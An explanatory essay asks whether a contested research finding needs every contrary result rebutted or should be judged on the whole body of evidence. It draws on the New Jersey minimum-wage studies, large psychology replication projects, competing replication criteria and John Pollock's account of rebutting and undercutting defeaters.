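# Weighing contested findings: must a contrary result be rebutted, or is the whole body of evidence what counts?

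## Two rules for trusting a disputed finding

Published studies of the same question often disagree, and researchers, editors and policy advisers tend to use one of two rules to decide what to trust. Both rules concern the *contrary result*, a published result that, taken at face value, counts against a finding. Under the *rebuttal requirement*, nobody should trust the finding until someone has answered each contrary result. Under *aggregate weighing*, people should trust the finding to the degree that the relevant evidence as a whole supports it, and an unanswered contrary result is weighed with the rest.

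The two rules probably lead to the same conclusion on most questions, but to different ones when the literature is large, old and split. One example is the literature on whether minimum wages reduce employment, which economists have been debating for more than thirty years.

### New Jersey, 1992

On April 1, 1992, New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour, while the minimum in neighbouring Pennsylvania did not change. Card and Krueger (1994), in *Minimum Wages and Employment*, used this difference as a rough experiment. They surveyed 410 fast-food restaurants in the two states shortly before the rise and again seven to eight months after it. They then compared the change in staffing in each state, to cancel out anything that affected both equally, such as the recession then under way.

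The standard theory of a competitive labour market predicts that employers cut staff when the minimum wage goes up. Card and Krueger found the reverse. With each part-timer counted as half a job, the average New Jersey restaurant gained 0.59 jobs while the average Pennsylvania restaurant lost 2.16. New Jersey's relative gain was 2.76 jobs after rounding, or about 13%. They concluded that there was no indication of job losses.

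That 2.76 is an *effect size*, an estimate of how much difference the law made. A survey of 410 other restaurants would have given a somewhat different number. The *standard error*, here 1.36 jobs, is the typical distance between a study's estimate and the value that unlimited data would give. The 95% *confidence interval* extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, here from 0.09 to 5.43 jobs. If researchers repeated an unbiased survey many times and calculated the interval the same way, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true value. This interval only just excludes zero, so by convention the estimate is *statistically significant* at the 5% level. This means that if the law had no effect, chance alone would produce an estimate this far from zero less than one time in twenty.

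A significant result doesn't show what effects the same study could have missed. That depends on the study's *power*, the probability that it detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Suppose the law really cut employment by 4.6%, a little under one job in a New Jersey restaurant with 20.4 jobs. With a standard error of 1.36, a survey like Card and Krueger's would produce a significant result only about one time in ten. Its power reaches 80%, the usual target, only for effects of about 3.8 jobs, nearly a fifth of the staff.

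The obvious remedy is *replication*, which means repeating the study with new data to see whether the result holds. If a second survey of the same precision had found a loss of 0.94 jobs, a *meta-analysis*, which statistically combines estimates from several studies, would average the two into a gain of 0.91 jobs, with a smaller standard error of 0.96. The new interval would run from about −1.0 to 2.8, and because it includes zero, the result would no longer be significant.

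### Payroll records against a telephone survey

The 4.6% in that example comes from Neumark and Wascher's *The Effect of New Jersey's Minimum Wage Increase on Fast-Food Employment*, which re-examined the same event in 1995 using payroll records from 230 restaurants of the same four chains. They objected that Card and Krueger's telephone survey was noisy, since staffing changes varied three times as much in it as in the payroll data. They also disputed its result. In the payroll records, New Jersey employment fell 4.6% relative to Pennsylvania, significant at the 5% level. This implies an *elasticity* of −0.24 (a 10% rise in the minimum wage goes with a 2.4% fall in jobs). Card and Krueger's data had implied a 17.6% rise in employment for comparable restaurants.

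Card and Krueger checked their survey result against other data. For *A Reanalysis of the Effect of the New Jersey Minimum Wage Increase* (1998), they obtained Bureau of Labor Statistics payroll data and found similar or slightly faster employment growth in New Jersey than in Pennsylvania. They also studied a 1996 federal increase that raised the minimum wage in Pennsylvania but not in New Jersey, and again found no relative job loss where the wage rose. They traced the disagreement to a small set of restaurants under a single franchisee, who had supplied the original Pennsylvania records. Some firms in the original payroll sample had also reported weekly and others every two weeks or monthly. Once Card and Krueger allowed for that, the difference between the states disappeared.

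The dispute reached the *American Economic Review* in a comment by Wascher and Neumark (2000), again titled *Minimum Wages and Employment*, and a reply of the same title by Card and Krueger in the same issue. The reply's conclusion was more cautious than the original survey's and no longer included the 13% gain. CEPR's *Krueger and the Minimum Wage*, a think tank's defence of Krueger, quotes the reply as concluding that the law had "little or no systematic effect" on fast-food employment in the state.

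Card and Krueger probably had the stronger case on the direction of the effect, because they used broader data and could point to the source of the contrary result. The complaint about noise has more merit. Card and Krueger themselves estimated that measurement error made up about 30% of the variation in reported employment, by comparing the answers from 11 restaurants that interviewers had accidentally called twice in the first wave.

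### Everyone has debunked everyone

Scott Alexander's blog post *Beware The Man Of One Study* (Slate Star Codex, 2014) gives two composite summaries of what a reader would find on looking up whether minimum wages reduce employment, one in the style of conservative websites and one in the style of left-wing ones. In the conservative version, critics "immediately debunked" Card and Krueger, and dozens of studies since have confirmed that minimum wages destroy jobs. In the left-wing version, Card and Krueger overturned the old view, more than fifty replications followed, and only people attached to "long-debunked theories" still worry about job losses. Each summary includes its own meta-analyses, survey of economists and petition (five hundred signatures against a rise, more than six hundred for one).

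Both composites are right about the debunking in a limited sense, since Neumark and Wascher replied to Card and Krueger, who then replied to them. But if any reply is enough to dismiss a study, each side can dismiss the other's and feel that it has read everything.

Alexander advised distrusting anyone who presents less than a fairly complete survey of the research, with the studies selected by people who have no stake in the outcome. Complete surveys of the minimum wage research exist, but their conclusions also conflict.

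In *Myth or Measurement*, Neumark and Shirley (2021) collected 70 papers on American minimum wages published since 1992 and took from each the estimate that best captured its conclusion, asking the authors wherever they could. In their 2022 revision, 79.2% of these estimates are negative and 46.2% are negative and statistically significant at the 5% level, while 3.8% are positive and significant. They argue that denying job losses requires discarding or ignoring most of the evidence.

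In *Publication Selection Bias in Minimum-Wage Research*, Doucouliagos and Stanley (2008) averaged 1,474 estimates from 64 American studies and got a mean elasticity of −0.190. They then corrected for *publication bias*, the distortion that arises when the chance of publication depends on the result, and the mean moved to +0.041. They considered this too small to matter in practice and saw no meaningful job losses left.

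The uncorrected averages differ less than the conclusions drawn from them. Neumark and Shirley's mean, −0.148, is not far from Doucouliagos and Stanley's uncorrected one, though the two pairs covered different sets of studies (Neumark and Shirley left out older studies that rely on national trends over time). Much of the gap comes from the correction for publication bias, which depends on a judgment about whether the published studies are a fair sample. Neumark and Shirley doubt that the sample is as skewed as the correction implies. They point out that better research designs can produce estimates that are both more negative and less precise, a pattern that looks just like publication bias.

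Part of the disagreement also comes from answering different questions. *Own-Wage Elasticity* (Dube and Zipperer, 2024) compares jobs lost with wages gained across 72 published studies. In the median study, job losses offset only about 13% of the potential gain in earnings. That effect is negative, which fits a count in which most estimates fall below zero, but it is also small, as the other camp has been saying. The reviewers are also participants in the dispute, since Neumark, Shirley or both wrote 11 of the 70 papers in their own count.

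In *A meta-analysis may not mean much*, a response to Alexander, the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours admits that it had sometimes moved too quickly on the basis of a single meta-analysis. Its remedy was to check for equally strong evidence with the opposite result before changing one's mind much.

### The rebuttal requirement in three strengths

People who say that a finding "has not dealt with" some contrary study may have any of these in mind:

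- Strict form: trust a finding only after someone has answered every contrary result.
- Moderate form: trust a finding only after someone has answered every contrary result that is credible (the methods are sound enough that a competent reader would take it seriously) and material (if correct, it would change the conclusion).
- Disclosure form: trust a finding only if those who present it cite the contrary results and discuss them. They do not have to win the argument.

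An answer to a contrary result here means a reason to stop counting that result against the finding, or to give it less weight. Philosophers would call such a reason a defeater.

The strict form can keep us from accepting a true finding even when nobody has done anything wrong. Alexander imagines a drug that works weakly. About 15 studies find the weak benefit, 5 find that the drug is very good, 5 find that it does harm and 1 finds that it may be dangerous. Ordinary variation between studies can produce that spread. The six unfavourable studies may have no flaws, so the required rebuttals might never come. Accepting "that was bad luck" as a rebuttal would let people dismiss any inconvenient study.

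New contrary results also keep appearing. California raised the minimum wage for fast-food chains to $20 an hour in April 2024. A sceptical commentary in The Sling describes a July 2025 working paper that put the job loss at 2.7%. Another working paper, *Labor market effects of California's $20 fast-food minimum wage*, reports both positive and negative estimates and suggests modest or no losses. In *Modern Difference-in-Differences, Same Old Answer*, Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez (2026) reanalysed the data behind two prominent papers that had found little or no effect, and generally found significant losses. Dube, who co-wrote both of those earlier papers, has meanwhile argued in *A Minimum Wage Natural Experiment Has Been Running for Over a Decade* that the states with the largest increases show no sign of larger losses. Under the strict form, a reader in 2026 can't trust either the claim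 that minimum wages reduce employment or the claim that they don't, and there is no reason to expect that to change.

The moderate form handles the New Jersey exchange much better. Neumark and Wascher's result was credible because it came from payroll records of the same chains, and material because it had the opposite sign. It deserved an answer, and everybody learned something from the work Card and Krueger did to produce one. But somebody has to decide which results are credible, and the two camps in a split field will disagree about that.

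Disclosure is the easiest of the three, and people still fail to do it. Neumark and Shirley open with Paul Krugman's 2015 claim that there is "just no evidence" that raising the minimum wage reduces employment, at least from a level as low as America's. A defender of that view can argue that the negative estimates are biased or too small to matter, but a reader who saw only Krugman's claim would not learn that most published estimates are negative.

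### Three ways to weigh everything

Aggregate weighing also comes in several forms, and "the weight of the evidence" can refer to any of them. (Neumark and Shirley quote a 2019 letter from scores of economists in which the weight of the evidence shows little or no job loss, and an economist writing the same year for whom it suggests losses that are not negligible.)

*Counting* means tallying the studies for and against, as Neumark and Shirley did. The tally is easy to check and hard to fudge once the list of studies is fixed. But a simple count gives a small, noisy study the same weight as a large, precise one, and it ignores the size of the effects.

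*Pooling* means combining the estimates into an average, usually one that gives more weight to the precise studies. Weighting Doucouliagos and Stanley's 1,474 estimates by precision shrinks their mean from −0.190 to −0.054, even before any correction for bias. Neumark and Shirley object to averaging in this field at all. They argue that studies of teenagers, of restaurants and of workers whose pay the law directly raised measure different quantities. In their own tally, the mean elasticity is −0.270 for directly affected workers but roughly zero for low-wage industries.

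*Judging by probability* means starting from how plausible the finding was beforehand and adjusting for each result by its *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the result is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. In the New Jersey case, two possible hypotheses are that the law had no effect and that it cost 4.6% of jobs. Card and Krueger's survey estimate was about five times more probable under no effect. Neumark and Wascher's estimate was significant at the 5% level, so it was at least six or seven times more probable under the 4.6% loss, though this comparison favours their estimate because the hypothesis matches it exactly. Taken at face value, the two studies nearly cancel, and someone who began undecided would remain so. The later data from the Bureau of Labor Statistics would then make no effect the more probable hypothesis. However, this calculation assumes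 that the studies are independent and free of bias, which is what the two sides disputed.

### What to believe, what to publish, what to act on

Each rule is appealing partly because it is applied to a different decision. Belief comes in degrees, so a rule that yields only "trust" or "do not trust" fits it badly. A reader who is 70% confident that New Jersey lost no jobs can move to 60% after reading the payroll study, without waiting for someone to settle the matter.

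Publication is closer to a yes-or-no decision, and an editor can fairly ask authors to address the best contrary study. An editor who requires this isn't claiming that the finding is false until they do. The editor also doesn't have to wait until the dispute is settled. The *American Economic Review* printed the comment and the reply together and let readers compare them. Neumark and Wascher could re-examine the 1994 article only because the journal hadn't held it back until every objection was answered.

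Action depends on consequences as well as evidence, and it often has a deadline. In March 1992, with New Jersey in recession, its legislature voted to spread the 80-cent increase over two years. The vote fell just short of the margin needed to override a veto, and the full increase took effect on April 1. Card and Krueger had finished their first round of restaurant interviews only weeks before and would not begin the second until November. The legislators could not wait for the study or its rebuttals, because even leaving the wage at $4.25 would have been a decision.

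## When two results contradict each other

To apply either rule, a reader must be able to tell when two results contradict each other. Two findings do so if they concern the same quantity, in the same kind of people and under the same conditions, and cannot both be true. Every estimate contains some chance error, so two studies of the same effect will almost never report the same number. They conflict only when the difference between their estimates is larger than chance would readily explain.

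### Significant in one study, not in the other

Suppose study A estimates an effect at 0.40 and study B estimates it at 0.20, each with a standard error of 0.15. A's estimate is 2.67 standard errors from zero, which is past the conventional significance threshold of 1.96, while B's is only 1.33. Someone who hears only that A's result was significant and B's wasn't may well conclude that B refutes A.

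The useful comparison is between the two estimates, which are 0.20 apart. The standard error of a difference between two independent estimates is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, here √(0.15² + 0.15²), or about 0.21, so A and B differ by only 0.94 standard errors. If both studies measured the same effect, their estimates would differ by at least this much about a third of the time by chance. B even strengthens the case for an effect, because the average of the two estimates is 0.30 with a standard error of 0.106, which puts it 2.83 standard errors from zero.

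If ten teams study a real effect, each with the usual 80% power, the chance that at least one gets a non-significant result is 89%. If every such result counts as contrary, the strict form of the rebuttal requirement means that researchers will have to rebut contrary results for almost any true finding that enough people study.

However, A and B don't confirm each other just because they don't conflict. If the true effects in the two studies differed by 0.20, this comparison would detect the difference only about 16% of the time. The difference would have to be about 0.59, which is larger than A's whole estimate, for the comparison to detect it 80% of the time.

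The first two New Jersey results contradict each other by this test. Card and Krueger's gain of 2.76 jobs per restaurant had a standard error of 1.36. Neumark and Wascher's loss of about 0.94 jobs was significant, so its standard error can't have been much above 0.48. The gap between the two results is 3.70 jobs, at least 2.6 times its standard error. This figure is approximate because both samples came from the same four chains and may have overlapped.

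The test also assumes that the two studies used separate data, but many contrary results come from reanalysing the same data. WesternU's *Can Published Findings Be Reproduced?*, a university summary of recent research, distinguishes *reproducibility* (the same analysis of the same data gives the same result), *robustness* (a different analysis of the same data gives the same result) and *replicability* (new data give the same result). Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez tested robustness when they reanalysed the data behind two minimum wage papers. Two analyses of one dataset share most of their chance error, so even a small gap between them can reflect the analysts' choices, which the two sides then need to debate.

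### Different quantities, different conditions

Some results appear to contradict each other only because the studies measured different things. In Neumark and Shirley's tally of minimum-wage studies, for example, the average estimate showed job losses for directly affected workers but roughly none for low-wage industries. Both can be true, because an industry can replace its lowest-paid workers with others and still employ as many people.

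Population and conditions are harder to settle, since no study repeats another exactly. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 2009 study of American political behaviour that used President Obama as a stimulus. A team repeating it today could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of whatever country the participants live in. The right choice depends on which features of the stimulus matter to the original claim. A researcher who calls a new study a replication therefore commits to a theory about which differences don't affect the result.

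That theory can be wrong, so when a finding fails to replicate, its authors can reasonably ask whether the new study tested their claim. But they can always find some difference between the two studies. The claim that a difference explains the failure becomes persuasive when someone restores the missing condition and the effect comes back.

### A hundred psychology studies

Psychologists had this argument on a large scale after 2015, when *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* reported 100 replications of studies published in three leading journals in 2008. The 270 contributors to the Open Science Collaboration, which ran the project, used the original materials when available and asked the original authors to review their plans.

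Ninety-seven of the original studies reported a positive result. The replications had 92% power on average. If all 97 effects had been real and accurately estimated, about 89 should have been significant again, but only 35 were. On a correlation scale, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, the average effect fell from 0.403 to 0.197.

The collaboration also used criteria for success other than the one that gave the 35, and these produced quite different rates. The table also applies them to the earlier example, with A as the original study and B as the replication.

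| Criterion for success | Verdict on A and B | Success rate in the 2015 project |
|---|---|---|
| The replication is significant in the same direction | Failure | 36% |
| The replication team judges that it succeeded | Up to the team | 39% |
| The original estimate lies inside the replication's 95% confidence interval | Success (0.40 lies between −0.09 and 0.49) | 47% |
| The original and the replication, pooled, are significant | Success | 68% |

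Significance is simple to check, but it puts a replication that just misses the 5% threshold in the same category as one that finds no effect. The teams' judgments mostly followed significance, so they add little independent information.

An imprecise replication can pass the interval criterion because its interval is wide enough to include almost anything, while a precise one can fail even though it confirms a real but smaller effect. The expected success rate is also below 95%, because the original estimate has chance error too. When two equally precise studies measure an identical effect, the original estimate falls inside the replication's 95% interval only about 83% of the time. For the 73 pairs where the collaboration could calculate an expected success rate, it expected 78.5% and got 41.1%.

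Pooling gives the most favorable results, partly because it includes the original result, which was nearly always significant. The collaboration's 68% assumes that the original results were unbiased, which is a big assumption. Suppose the true effect is 0.20, as B found, and journals publish only significant results. A study with a standard error of 0.15 will then be published only if its estimate is at least 0.294, and published estimates will average about 0.39. In that case, A's 0.40 is about what a reader should expect, and the pooled 0.30 is too high.

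For the same reason, a smaller effect in a replication doesn't show that the original researchers did anything wrong. Some shrinkage is normal when researchers pick statistically significant findings to replicate.

### Did the replicators get it wrong?

Gilbert, King and colleagues argued in *Comment on "Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science"* (2016) that the project had made three statistical errors and that its data were consistent with the opposite conclusion, that the reproducibility of psychology is quite high.

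Part of the dispute was about how many replications should fail by chance alone. The psychologist Lakens (2016) said nobody can know. He blamed some of the confusion on the interval criterion. He called its success rate basically impossible to interpret and very easy to misinterpret, and gave the comment by Gilbert and colleagues as an example.

Gilbert and colleagues also argued that many replications had departed from the original methods. They noted that replications failed more often when the original authors had not endorsed the plan, and concluded that the departures had "biased the replication studies toward failure". As the blogger deevybee (2018) objected, this assumes that authors withheld endorsement only because the methods differed, but the unendorsed group included authors who had never responded. Authors who privately doubt an effect may also be less willing to endorse a replication,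 which would produce the same link even if every replication followed the original methods.

Anderson, Bahník and colleagues (2016), in *Response to Comment on "Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science"*, made a similar complaint about drawing causal conclusions from selectively interpreted correlations. They said the data allowed both optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about reproducibility but did not yet warrant either. In *A Response to the Reply to Our Technical Comment*, Gilbert and colleagues said they were delighted that the other side saw no grounds for pessimism, but they put less emphasis on the other side's rejection of their own optimism.

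The reply seems right about what one replication per study can show. A drop from an expected 89 successes to 35 is far too large to be explained by the replications' limited power. But it could come from inflated original estimates, poor replications or both, and we can't tell which from the totals alone.

An experiment could partly test whether flawed protocols explained the failed replications. *Many Labs 5* (Ebersole et al., 2020) retested ten of the 2015 replications whose designs the original researchers had criticised before data collection. Only one of the ten had produced a significant result. The team revised the protocols, submitted them to formal expert review, and had several laboratories run both the 2015 and revised versions of each study. If bad protocols had been hiding real effects, the revised versions should have found clearly stronger effects. The median correlation was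 0.05 with the revised protocols and 0.04 with the old ones, against 0.37 in the original studies.

This is strong evidence against the protocol defence, which should have worked best for these replications because the original authors had complained about them. It doesn't show that protocols never matter, or rule out a condition that the reviewers also missed. But anyone who still blames the protocol for one of the nine failures should probably say which feature the reviewers missed and test it.

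### Thirteen criteria and no agreed winner

Newer results come from SCORE, a programme that the American defence research agency DARPA funded to study the credibility of social and behavioural science. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), 865 researchers took part, and the programme produced three papers in *Nature* and six preprints.

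In the replication paper, Tyner and colleagues tested 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in 54 journals across fields such as economics, education, psychology and sociology. Independent reviewers, and an original author if one agreed to help, checked each design in advance. The median power to detect the original effect was 99.6%.

About half of the papers (49.3%) replicated in the sense of a significant result with the original pattern. Another 40.4% gave a null result, and 9.7% gave a significant result with an opposing pattern. These last two outcomes mean different things, though people usually count both as failures. A significant opposite result is hard to reconcile with the original claim if the study tested the same thing. A null result may be compatible with a smaller effect in the original direction, and smaller effects were common, with the median correlation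 falling from 0.25 to 0.10.

Tyner and colleagues then scored the same replications by thirteen yes-or-no criteria. The success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%, with pooling again at the top. Not every criterion could handle every study, so some of the spread comes from differences in the sample, but much of it comes from the questions the criteria ask:

- Criteria that compare effect sizes tended to give low rates. They count a replication as a failure if its effect is much smaller than the original, and also if it is much larger.
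- A criterion called *small telescopes* asks whether the replication rules out any effect that the original study could have had a reasonable chance of detecting. It calculates the effect for which the original had 33% power and treats the replication as a failure only if its result is significantly smaller. For study A that effect is about 0.23. B's estimate of 0.20 is not significantly smaller, so B passes.
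- The *sceptical p-value* starts from a prior belief just doubtful enough to make the original result unconvincing, and asks whether the replication data conflict with that doubt.

The criteria also often disagreed about individual papers. The median correlation between pairs of criteria was 0.51, although statistical significance and the researchers' subjective judgments agreed almost perfectly, at 0.98. Tyner and colleagues don't say which criterion is best. They write that whether any one study replicated matters little in the long run, because replicability depends on a cumulative body of evidence.

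The philosopher Samuel Fletcher had gone further in *How (Not) to Measure Replication* (2021), which examined the criteria of the 2015 project. He argued that significance, effect size comparisons, confidence intervals and subjective assessment all have conceptual or formal faults that refinements don't remove. He preferred a form of meta-analysis that drops the assumption that a study must either replicate or not, so that a replication simply adds an estimate and its precision to the total evidence.

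A yes-or-no verdict on significance leaves out the size of the effect. Suppose a third study, C, repeats A and estimates the effect at 0.05, with a standard error of 0.03. That is 1.67 standard errors from zero, so C fails the significance criterion, just as B did. But pooling A with B gives 0.30, while pooling A with C gives about 0.06, because C gets 25 times the weight of A. Both averages are significant, so an analyst who pools the studies but reports only a yes or no still omits this difference.

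Fletcher's account of how evidence should affect belief is convincing, but it's less complete as a guide to what to do with a surprising replication, because an average doesn't explain why the results differ. C and A are 2.3 standard errors apart, and someone ought to find out why before trusting their average. Pooling also carries over any bias in the original estimate, so people who disagree about whether to trust A will disagree instead about how much weight to give it.

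### Same direction or same size

If several replications exist, a reader can ask whether all the results agree, but statisticians disagree about what agreement means. *Consistency of Effects Is Important in Replication* (Hedges and Schauer, 2019) defends Q tests, which assess whether the true effects in a set of studies are similar in size. It responds to a comment by Mathur and VanderWeele, who pointed out that testing the replications alone can show that they agree with each other, but not that they agree with the original.

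Hedges and Schauer accept this. They say they designed their methods for settings with little publication bias, such as planned replication programmes, and that elsewhere they would include the original study unless there was good reason to suspect bias. As reassurance, they note that in an earlier project of 16 experiments, the original estimate was smaller than the average replication about half the time. That reassurance doesn't extend to the Open Science Collaboration's project, where the original effect was larger in 82 of 99 pairs.

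Mathur and VanderWeele instead estimate the proportion of true effects above a chosen threshold, such as zero, and calculate how surprising the original result would be if it came from the same distribution as the replications.

Hedges and Schauer object to the threshold with an invented example of five close replications whose true effects are 0.1, 0.2, 5, 10 and 20. The proportion above zero is 100%, yet few scientists would say that the first and last studies had replicated each other. An effect that varies 200-fold under supposedly identical conditions suggests that the experimenters have little control over what they are studying.

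The example is good, but whether it counts against the threshold depends on what the reader wants to know. Someone deciding whether a treatment ever does harm may care mainly that all the effects are positive, but someone choosing a dose needs to know whether to expect an effect of 0.1 or 20. Hedges and Schauer agree that the analysis should fit the purpose, and they suggest using the proportion of effects between a lower and an upper limit as a compromise.

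Their objection to singling out the original study is more serious. Suppose an original study finds a real effect, and in the replication the true effect is zero. A test of the difference between them has 80% power only if the original effect is about 2.8 times the standard error of the difference. If the two studies are equally precise, that is about 4 times the standard error of either one. A study with an effect that large has roughly 98% power on its own, the minimum that Hedges and Schauer give. Study A would have had about 76% power even if its estimate of 0.40 were exactly right.

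More replications help less than one would expect, because they don't reduce the chance error in the original study. Suppose the true effect in study A's laboratory was 0.40, and so many other teams repeat the study that they establish beyond doubt a true effect of 0.20 in their own laboratories. A test of whether A is consistent with their result would still detect the difference only about 27% of the time. The rest of the time, A's defenders could correctly say that nobody had shown its result to be inconsistent with the replications.

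## What it takes to answer a contrary result

The moderate form of the rebuttal requirement calls for an answer to every credible and material contrary result, but people in a dispute seldom agree on what counts as an answer. The American philosopher John Pollock spent decades on a more general version of this problem in his work on *defeasible* reasoning, in which a reason supports a conclusion without guaranteeing it. A person may have to give up such a conclusion after learning more, even though everything they knew before is still true. Anything that removes or weakens the support is called a *defeater*.

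### Red lights and unreliable ornithologists

An object that looks red gives you a reason to believe that it is red. If a trustworthy friend who has handled it tells you that it is white, you have a *rebutting defeater*, a reason to believe that it is not red. Pollock (1994), in *Justification and Defeat*, also described the *undercutting defeater*, a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the conclusion. Suppose you learn that the object is lit by red lights, which can make things that aren't red look red. You can no longer judge its colour by its appearance, but you have no new reason to think it isn't red, because red things also look red under red light.

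Sturgeon's *Undercutting Defeat & Edgington's Burglar* gives an example closer to research. A pollster asks 1,000 Texans how they will vote, and 87% say Republican. The pollster then comes to believe that the respondents chose their answers by flipping a coin. If they did, the poll is worthless, even though the coin flips are no evidence that Texans will vote some other way.

A published rebuttal is a reply to a paper and may contain either kind of defeater, so it differs from a rebutting defeater. Neumark and Wascher's reply to Card and Krueger contained both kinds. Their payroll records were a rebutting defeater because they showed a job loss where Card and Krueger's telephone survey had shown a gain. Neumark and Wascher also complained that the survey was noisy, which was an undercutting defeater and didn't depend on what the payroll records showed.

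A defeater can itself be defeated. In *Defeasible Reasoning*, Pollock imagines someone who has seen only white swans and concludes that all swans are white. Herbert, an ornithologist, says that some are not. Then Simon, who is very reliable, says that Herbert is incompetent. Simon has said nothing about swans, but his remark defeats Herbert's, so the person can again conclude that all swans are white.

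A successful reply to a contrary result leaves the original finding only as well supported as it was before that result appeared, but people in a dispute often treat the reply as if it were new evidence for their side.

### Do separate reasons add up?

Aggregate weighing assumes that several studies can support a finding better than one can. Pollock (2001) questioned the general principle behind this in *Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification*, writing, "I doubt that epistemic reasons do accrue". Suppose Brown tells you that the president of Fredonia has been assassinated, and Smith then tells you the same. Pollock thought that this gives you one reason to believe it, that two people agree, rather than two reasons that add up to a stronger one. The strength of that reason depends, in his view, on how often people who agree are right. Agreement is better evidence than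 a single report if people speak independently, but worse if they mostly back up each other's stories when the stories are invented. He took a conclusion with two separate undefeated arguments to be only as well justified as the stronger argument makes it.

If this were applied mechanically to research, one study contradicting a finding would cancel ten equally strong studies supporting it, because the ten would count for no more than one. That is close to the strict form of the rebuttal requirement.

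But Pollock's treatment of the two witnesses avoids this. The reader should ask how often a finding is true when ten studies of this kind support it and one does not, which is a question about the evidence as a whole. So his doubt is mainly a warning against adding up studies without checking whether they are independent, and it is not an objection to weighing all the evidence together.

Pollock also denied that justification behaves like probability. In his example, an engineer calculates the size of a girder from 100 independent measurements, each 99% likely to be right. The chance that all of them are right is only 37%, yet the engineer uses them without hesitation. The example isn't decisive, because a bridge with a reasonable safety margin can survive a few bad measurements, so the engineer doesn't have to believe that every measurement is right.

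### Four kinds of answer

A researcher who wants to answer a contrary result can try to do one of four things:

- Show an error in it. Card and Krueger did this when they traced the payroll result to a small set of restaurants and to differences in how often firms reported.
- Show that it concerns another question. A job loss among directly affected workers doesn't contradict a finding of no loss across a low-wage industry.
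- Outweigh it with stronger evidence for the finding, and leave it unexplained.
- Explain both results together. In a labour market where employers can hold wages down, for example, economic theory allows a modest minimum wage to raise employment and a high one to reduce it.

Showing an error in the contrary result is the most satisfying answer, but it works only if there is an error and someone can find it. The claim that the result concerns another question is the easiest to abuse, because no two studies are identical. An explanation of both results is also easy to abuse if its only support is that it fits them. The explanation in the minimum wage example would become persuasive if someone measured employers' power over wages separately and found job gains mainly where that power was greatest.

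Outweighing a contrary result looks like the weakest answer, since the critic never learns why the study came out as it did. People who insist on a rebuttal usually want one of the other answers, but they seldom spell out the argument that would entitle them to it.

### The strict form as an argument

The strict form of the rebuttal requirement follows from three premises:

1. Nobody should trust a finding without undefeated justification for it.
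2. A contrary result is a defeater.
3. A defeater stays in force until something defeats it.

In a 1994 paper, Pollock treats a belief as justified only if an undefeated argument supports it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* describes defeaters as remaining in force until they are themselves defeated.

"Defeat" can mean two things. McGrath (2021), in *Undercutting Defeat*, uses the word both for losing a justification and for having less of one. If a small reduction counts as defeat, a contrary result is nearly always a defeater, but then trust does not require undefeated justification, because almost every belief about the world has some evidence against it. If only a complete loss counts, trust does require undefeated justification, but most contrary results are not defeaters. The argument therefore works only if "defeat" changes meaning between the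 first premise and the second.

In the earlier example, at least one of ten teams studying a real effect was likely to miss it by chance. With 20 teams, the probability of at least one miss is 98.8%. A single miss therefore can't be enough to make a finding unjustified, or we could trust almost nothing that many teams have studied.

A defender of the strict form can fairly reply that a miss is often not a conflict, as studies A and B showed. A better test of conflict would therefore reduce the problem, but it wouldn't remove it. Even if we knew the exact size of the effect, a sound study's estimate would land more than 1.96 standard errors away from it one time in twenty. With 20 such studies, there is a 64% chance that at least one would conflict with the true effect.

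The reply works much better for results that are significant in the opposite direction. A sound study with 80% power would produce one by chance only about once in a million times, so about one in 50,000 sets of 20 such studies would contain one. Such a result probably reflects a flaw in one of the studies or a real difference between them, and it's reasonable to ask which.

### A thief, his mother and a missing letter

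Misleading reports may also deserve to be taken seriously. In a standard example described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, you see Tom Grabit slip a library book under his coat and leave. His mother then says that he was abroad that day and that his identical twin was at the library. She is a compulsive liar and there is no twin, but until you learn this, you should doubt that Tom took the book, even though you saw him do it.

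The mother's story undercuts your evidence as well as rebutting your conclusion, because an identical twin would explain why you mistook someone else for Tom. If she had only insisted that Tom was at home all day, you would probably have gone on trusting what you saw. So this case may not show that even a bad contrary result has to be answered, although it seems to.

Philosophers disagree about how strong a defeater must be. Alvin Plantinga held that even an irrational belief can defeat a well-supported one for the person who holds both. William Alston replied that a belief can defeat another only if it has more warrant. Michael Bergmann found Alston's view plausible as an account of how people ought to change their beliefs, which is what a reader of conflicting studies wants to know. On Alston's view, a weak study can't defeat a strong body of evidence, whether or not anyone has replied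 to it.

The remaining premise, that a defeater stays in force until something defeats it, is true, but evidence can defeat a rebutting defeater without explaining it. Pollock once believed that a defeater weaker than the argument it opposed had no effect at all. By 2001 he thought that it reduced the justification. If an argument of strength *x* supports a finding and an argument of strength *y* opposes it, the finding keeps a justification of *x* − *y* when *y* is smaller than *x*, and none otherwise. The subtraction follows from some simplifying assumptions and nobody should take it too literally, but it allows a finding to survive an unexplained contrary result.

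In Plantinga's example, a letter goes missing from a department chair's office. You had a motive and an opportunity to steal it, and a reliable colleague reports seeing you nearby. But you clearly remember spending the day in the woods. Your memory is strong enough to outweigh the evidence against you, even though you can't explain why your colleague is mistaken.

More evidence of the same kind, however, does not remove an undercutting defeater. Someone who knows about the red lights learns nothing more about the object's colour by looking at it a hundred more times, and a pollster can't fix the Texas poll by asking another thousand people who flip coins. Someone could answer the defeater by showing that the lights were off, or by looking at the object in daylight, which settles its colour whether or not the lights were on.

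The rebuttal requirement holds for credible objections that undercut all the evidence on one side. Someone has to show that the objection is mistaken or find evidence that it doesn't affect. Most contrary results only support the opposite conclusion. But a test showing that an instrument gives the same reading when there is nothing to measure would undercut the evidence gathered with it.

### What a contrary result contradicts

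Even Karl Popper, who is famous for the idea that scientific theories can be refuted but never proved, did not side with the strict form. He wrote in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* that a few stray observations would hardly lead scientists to reject a theory, and that they should treat it as falsified only when someone discovers a reproducible effect that refutes it.

For Popper, then, a contrary result needs an answer only once it has been shown to be reproducible. This is a sensible condition for a theory that has passed many tests. It gives much less protection to a finding from one study, because that finding hasn't been shown to be reproducible either.

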